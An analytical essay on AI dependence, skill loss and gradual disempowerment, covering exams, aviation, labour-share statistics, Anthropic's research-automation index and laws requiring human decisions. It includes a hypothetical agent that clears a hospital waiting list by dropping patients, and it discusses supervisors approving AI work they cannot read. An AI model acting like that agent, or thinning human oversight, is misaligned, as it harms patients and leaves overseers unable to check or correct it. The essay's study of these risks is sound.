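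Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*. When pupils used calculators in both lessons and tests, their calculation and problem-solving improved. When they used calculators only in lessons, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held back their skills.

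What a test measures depends on whether it allows the tool. Suppose one class spends a year using calculators and another does not. With calculators, the first class scores 85, which is 23 points more than the second class scores without them. When neither class has calculators, both score 62. Only the test without calculators shows whether pupils could manage if they lost them. Employers who measure how much their staff produce with AI are giving the equivalent of the test with calculators.

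These pupils probably kept their skills because their teachers still taught arithmetic by hand and added the calculator to those lessons. A firm that gives all its routine work to a model takes away its juniors' practice, so they may be more like fourth-graders who get calculators before they have learned to multiply. Neither analysis can show how well the same pupils did arithmetic at age 40, after two decades without a teacher to make them practise.

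Exam boards have helped to keep this teaching going. In England, pupils take three papers for the GCSE, the main mathematics qualification at 16, and may not use a calculator in the first. That paper carries a third of the marks, so teachers have a strong reason to teach mental and written arithmetic. The government also removed calculators from the national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014.

An exam board can also withdraw this protection. The SAT, a US college admissions test, included a section without calculators from 2016, but the digital version that American students have taken since 2024 allows them throughout. The change may be sensible. Engineers gave up slide rules in the 1970s, and hardly anyone would think that skill worth reviving. In terms of the re-entry test, G is negative in that case, so a high C(t) does no harm. A skill is worth preserving only if people may need it when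 the tool fails, or to learn or check something else.

### Who pays for practice

| | Was skill lost? | Did dependence grow? | Was skill restored? | Who paid for its upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flying | Hand control mostly lasted; navigation and fault-finding were weak | Probably, as computers took over navigation | Training has increased, but its effect is unclear | Airlines, because regulators made them |
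| Driving with GPS | Possibly | Reliance rose, but drivers did not feel more dependent | Unknown | Nobody |
| Celestial navigation | Yes, among new naval officers | Yes, while GPS had no human backup | Yes, at a basic level | The Navy, and merchant officers preparing for their licences |
| School arithmetic | Little sign of it, except in fourth grade | Unclear | Most schools never stopped teaching it | Schools, because exams required it |

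None of this shows that losing a skill leads people to delegate more. Pilots who navigate badly without a computer have a reason to rely on it, but airlines would probably have bought better flight computers even if pilots had kept their skills.

The precedents show that skills can survive decades of automation if somebody makes people practise. Failures in flying and in school are also easy to see, because investigators publish reports on crashes and pupils lose marks for wrong sums. Regulators and exam boards can then decide what people should be able to do without the tool, and test whether they can.

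Most office work has neither advantage. Suppose a company uses a model to draft its supplier contracts, and the model leaves out a clause that limits the company's liability. The omission may go unnoticed until a dispute four years later, which the company will probably settle privately. No investigator will ask whether its staff could still have drafted the contract themselves, and no outside body will require other companies to test their staff.

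Competition also discourages voluntary practice. At a company like the one where AI raised developers' output by 46%, developers who worked without AI on one day in 20 would produce 100 units that day instead of 146. The company would lose about 1.6% of its output, or more if the developers were out of practice. That is a small loss in return for keeping a skill, but a rival that skips the practice avoids it. Airlines do not have this problem with stall training because the rule applies to all of them.

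Accountants and lawyers already have professional bodies and entrance exams, and those bodies could set similar rules by requiring trainees to reconcile accounts or research a case without AI. But an entrance exam shows only that people had a skill when they qualified, while airlines have to keep testing their pilots throughout their careers. Customer service, marketing and most programming have no licensing body, so any practice without AI depends on the employer or the workers.

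Even a professional body with the power to require practice would have to decide what people should practise. Arithmetic and aircraft stalls have barely changed since calculators and autopilots arrived. Language models handle a much wider range of work than these older tools, and that work is changing. A rule written in 2026 that made programmers write routine code by hand might preserve a skill that still matters in 2036, or one that is obsolete by then.

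## Whether dependence on AI has reduced human influence

People can lose a skill for good without losing any influence. Few households could go back to living without electricity, and hardly anyone still knows how to run a home on candles and a coal range. Yet the power company has no say in what a family cooks or how it votes. If firms depended on language models in the same way, the dependence could be very expensive to reverse and still leave people in charge.

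### Five questions about a tool

Five questions help distinguish ordinary dependence from dependence that reduces people's control. They combine points from several authors and are not an established test. The insurer in the table is invented.

| Question | Household electricity | A model that decides insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Can users tell when it goes wrong? | Yes, the lights go out | Only if somebody re-examines the claims |
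| Can they stop using it? | Hardly | Only by hiring and training assessors |
| Are there rival suppliers? | In some countries; elsewhere regulators usually control the price | Yes, but a rival model may make the same mistakes |
| How many skills does it affect at once? | A few household ones | Reading evidence, weighing it and explaining a refusal |
| Do people lose bargaining power? | No | Yes, if the insurer no longer needs its assessors |

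Electricity does badly only on the second question, which the re-entry cost, C(t), measures. A high C(t) alone is therefore weak evidence of lost control.

The first question probably matters most, because an insurer that can't tell whether its model refuses valid claims can't know when to stop using it, even if stopping would be easy and rival suppliers exist. The answer to the last question can differ from person to person. The insurer's owners may gain control over claims while its assessors lose the power to strike.

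### Calculators and language models

Research on calculators found little lasting harm to pupils' arithmetic. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this should not reassure us about language models. A calculator is almost always right, it replaces one well-defined skill, and mistakes in mental arithmetic rarely do much damage. Language models are less reliable and affect many linked abilities, including writing, reasoning and judgement. Someone who loses the habit of reasoning carefully may also become worse at noticing the model's mistakes, and so trust it too much.

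Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a habit of using a model in place of one's own thinking. Either can occur alone. A lawyer who files a citation invented by a model has overrelied on it once, while a lawyer who has a model draft every argument may be overdependent even if all the drafts are good.

They have better evidence of overreliance. They had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and counted a case only when all three agreed. Overreliance incidents rose in number as AI spread and made up a sustained share of all incidents over the decade. That share doesn't show how often people rely on AI safely, because nobody reports those cases.

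The claim about linked abilities is plausible but largely untested, because the experiments on fractions, programming and colonoscopy each measured one skill. To test whether losing one skill weakens others, researchers could have some people delegate all their writing for a year and then measure how well they judge other people's arguments. The claim about reliability may also weaken as models improve. But greater reliability also gives people less practice at catching the failures that remain, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants.

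The main reply is that delegation extends people's reach. A shop owner who speaks no French can now answer customers in Lyon, and she still decides what to sell them. Managers have always achieved more by giving work to others. The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

This reply works well for the shop owner and the 100, but less well for the other 9,900 people a company of that size would once have needed, because they no longer have work to withhold.

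Control also requires more than setting the goal. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent to shorten the waiting list, and the agent removes every patient who fails to confirm by text message. She is still in control only if she finds out how the agent did it and can put the patients back. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, so people's influence may be limited by how much of this checking they can do.

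### What adoption figures leave out

Counting users cannot settle whether dependence on AI has reduced human influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everybody has AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting a lot of useful work done.

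The Census Bureau's survey would record the same answer from two hypothetical firms that each have a model draft 90% of their letters. At one, staff can usually predict what the model will write, and they rewrite its instructions when they dislike the result. At the other, staff just approve the drafts.

The post suggests looking at prediction as well as control. An artist who can produce the particular picture she has in mind has more power over the result than someone who generates 40 images and picks the best. One commenter compares a piano with software that can produce any sound wave. The software can make more sounds, but the piano gives a musician more usable control.

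Formal definitions of power also have this problem. Researchers have defined power mathematically as, roughly, the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. But in the post's example, a remote control for the universe would not empower someone who didn't know what the buttons did.

Two cheaper methods are to ask people whether they feel in control and to test reviewers with planted errors. A commenter notes that such tests mostly cover failures somebody expected, and that institutions can also fail after a reviewer has done her job. For example, a clerk who passes the test might correctly report that a customer was wrongly refused, but her employer might ignore the report because admitting the mistake could invite a lawsuit, leaving the customer without a remedy.

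### Labour's share of income

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several economic measures of human influence. Official statistics cover only the first of these four.

| Proposed measure | Latest US figure |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 53.0% of nonfarm business output, third quarter of 2026 |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No official series |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No official series |
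| Spending by AI without human supervision | No official series |

The 53.0% share is the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page of the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. That is a fall of about 0.9 percentage points.

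Revisions to the data are large compared with that fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a second-quarter figure of 52.8%, which the Bureau must since have raised if 53.0% is now the record low. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, put the first-quarter share at 54.1%, but by September the published figure was 53.7%.

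Labour's share has clearly been declining since well before language models. It was 65% in the early 1950s and still 63.9% in early 2000, according to Hiring Lab and Popular Information (2026). It has since fallen by roughly 11 points, about ten of them by the third quarter of 2025, at an average of 0.4 points a year. The latest year's fall is about twice that average, which might reflect AI or ordinary fluctuation.

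Commentators disagree about why labour's share of US income has fallen. Fortune (2026) quotes one who blames automation for replacing people and concentrating income. Shopifreaks' *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), a newsletter item that draws on the economist Gregory Daco, attributes the fall to productivity gains that mostly predate AI, citing a decade of automation, capital spending and slower hiring by firms that overstaffed after the pandemic. The two accounts overlap because automation includes warehouse robots as well as AI. To isolate the effect of language models, economists could compare labour's share in industries that delegate a lot of work to them with its share in similar industries that don't.

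A second measure, which leaves out what self-employed people earn, is even lower. Workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which they receive less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% comes from a third dataset, so comparing it with 53.0% or 49.6% exaggerates the fall.

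The figures resemble the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which prosperity hides a shrinking human share. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%, so workers could buy more even as their share of output shrank. But labour's share was falling before anyone delegated work to language models, so the resemblance is poor evidence that AI is the cause.

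Workers have not clearly lost bargaining power either. People tend to quit when they expect to find something better, and The Tribune reports that 3.4 million Americans quit their jobs in September, more than in August, while layoffs barely changed. But junior programmers could easily have lost bargaining power without a visible effect on these totals.

### Three things nobody counts

AI's share of output is hard to define. Suppose a translator charges $500 for a job, pays $5 to use a model, and keeps 90% of the words it drafted. AI produced 1% of the output measured by payment, but 90% measured by words. National accounts would record the $5 as a business expense and the rest as the translator's income.

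Corporate decisions raise a similar problem, because a manager's signature on a contract that a model recommended doesn't show whether the manager chose it or just accepted the recommendation. A firm could test this by having managers make their own choice in a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. If they picked the recommended supplier in 70 of 100 cases on their own, and in 98 after seeing the recommendation, the model would have changed at least 28 decisions. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the test measures how much the model influences decisions but not whether it makes them worse.

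Somebody would have to decide what counts as supervising spending. If a finance director lets an agent spend up to $10,000 a month and never looks at the purchases, she has set the limit but hasn't supervised the spending. Card companies may eventually be able to count some of this spending, since in 2025 Visa and Mastercard began introducing ways to identify purchases made by AI agents.

A website called *Tracking AI Influence* aims to gather indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. Having them in one place would be useful, but readers would need to interpret them as carefully as adoption figures, because AI can play a large part in an institution that people still control.

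### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. For this measure, called the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when it reaches a level the company labels AL4, at which people still supervise.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might misjudge how much a human colleague contributed outside the written record, for example in conversation over lunch. If the raters or their instructions changed between February and August, that could explain part of the rise. Outside researchers could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same tasks.

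Even so, measurement error would have to be enormous to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. The 26% figure also fits Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude's part took no time, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work could increase that speedup.

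This is the best available evidence for the third of the six predictions, that authority follows tasks. But it comes from a single company that builds the model, employs people who are unusually good at using it, and has strong reasons to automate its own research. The index also does not show how often supervisors overrule Claude. That matters because Anthropic's technical staff have far too little time to read everything their Claude sessions produce, so they must choose what to check.

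If Claude comes to lead most of the work on its successors, and supervisors approve what they have no time to read, the answer to the first of the five questions will be worse for everyone who uses those models, including people outside the lab.

### People who say they can't do without Claude

Individual dependence has a published measure too, though a narrow one. For *Who's in Charge?*, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations on Claude.ai for "reliance and dependency" at four levels:

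- **None:** the user treats AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it.
- **Mild:** the user checks with it habitually or feels some discomfort without it, but still functions.
- **Moderate:** the user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable.
- **Severe:** the user cannot function without it, and may say something like "I can't get through my day without you".

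Anthropic reported that, of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, roughly 1 in 150 showed mild reliance and 1 in 2,500 (about 600) showed severe reliance.

The rate counts conversations, not people. One severely dependent person who opens 50 conversations in a week could account for 50 of those cases, so the share of users affected may be much lower. It may also be higher if most affected users never mention their dependence, because each rating relies on what someone reveals in a single conversation. A programmer who has forgotten how to debug by hand but only asks Claude to fix the next error would be rated "none".

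The sample covers consumer accounts, and the researchers excluded purely technical exchanges before rating reliance, so the low rate provides very little evidence about firms. It does suggest that the most visible form of dependence, in which someone can barely decide whether to shower or eat first without asking an AI, was rare at the end of 2025.

### Money against AI rules

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies building AI already have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. In the United States, some of the industry has acted on that incentive. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

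That is a lot of money, but it only partly supports the prediction. Much of it came from investors and executives who expect AI to make them richer. For the scenario's loop to occur, companies would have to earn money by replacing people and then spend it on removing the limits to replacing more of them.

The industry is also divided, and AI money is funding both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation does not prove public spirit, since a company may favour rules that suit it better than its rivals.

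Efforts to regulate AI have had mixed results so far. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. New York passed a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, but the governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. More than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of its AI law. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. The European Commission's stated reason, that technical standards were not ready, was true, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered.

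### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws now reserve particular decisions for people. Resistance to automated decisions has grown most clearly in California. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the state's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone revives the bill's central idea. Since January 2025, the state has also required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

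The EU has a similar rule for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. Under a 2024 directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law.

How much these laws protect people depends on what the human reviewer does. Suppose a delivery company considers 2,000 suspensions a week. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each, the company needs eight or nine of them working full-time. If they spend 20 seconds on each, one person can finish in about 11 hours. A rule against AI-only decisions could allow both, because a human makes every decision either way.

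The directive partly addresses this by requiring companies to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to overrule those systems, and by forbidding companies from punishing them for doing so. That answers some of the forum commenter's worry about institutions that don't want to hear about errors. A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice goes further in one respect. It held that an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even when someone at the bank formally refuses the loan.

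These laws could also weaken the ratchet, in the same way as Spain's customer service rules. A company that must employ competent reviewers keeps some people in practice, which holds down C(t). Kulveit and colleagues nonetheless regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more it costs them. In the delivery example, careful review costs about eight salaries more than careless review. If AI made careful review look ten times as wasteful, regulators would have to inspect the reviewers' work as well as check that a reviewer exists.
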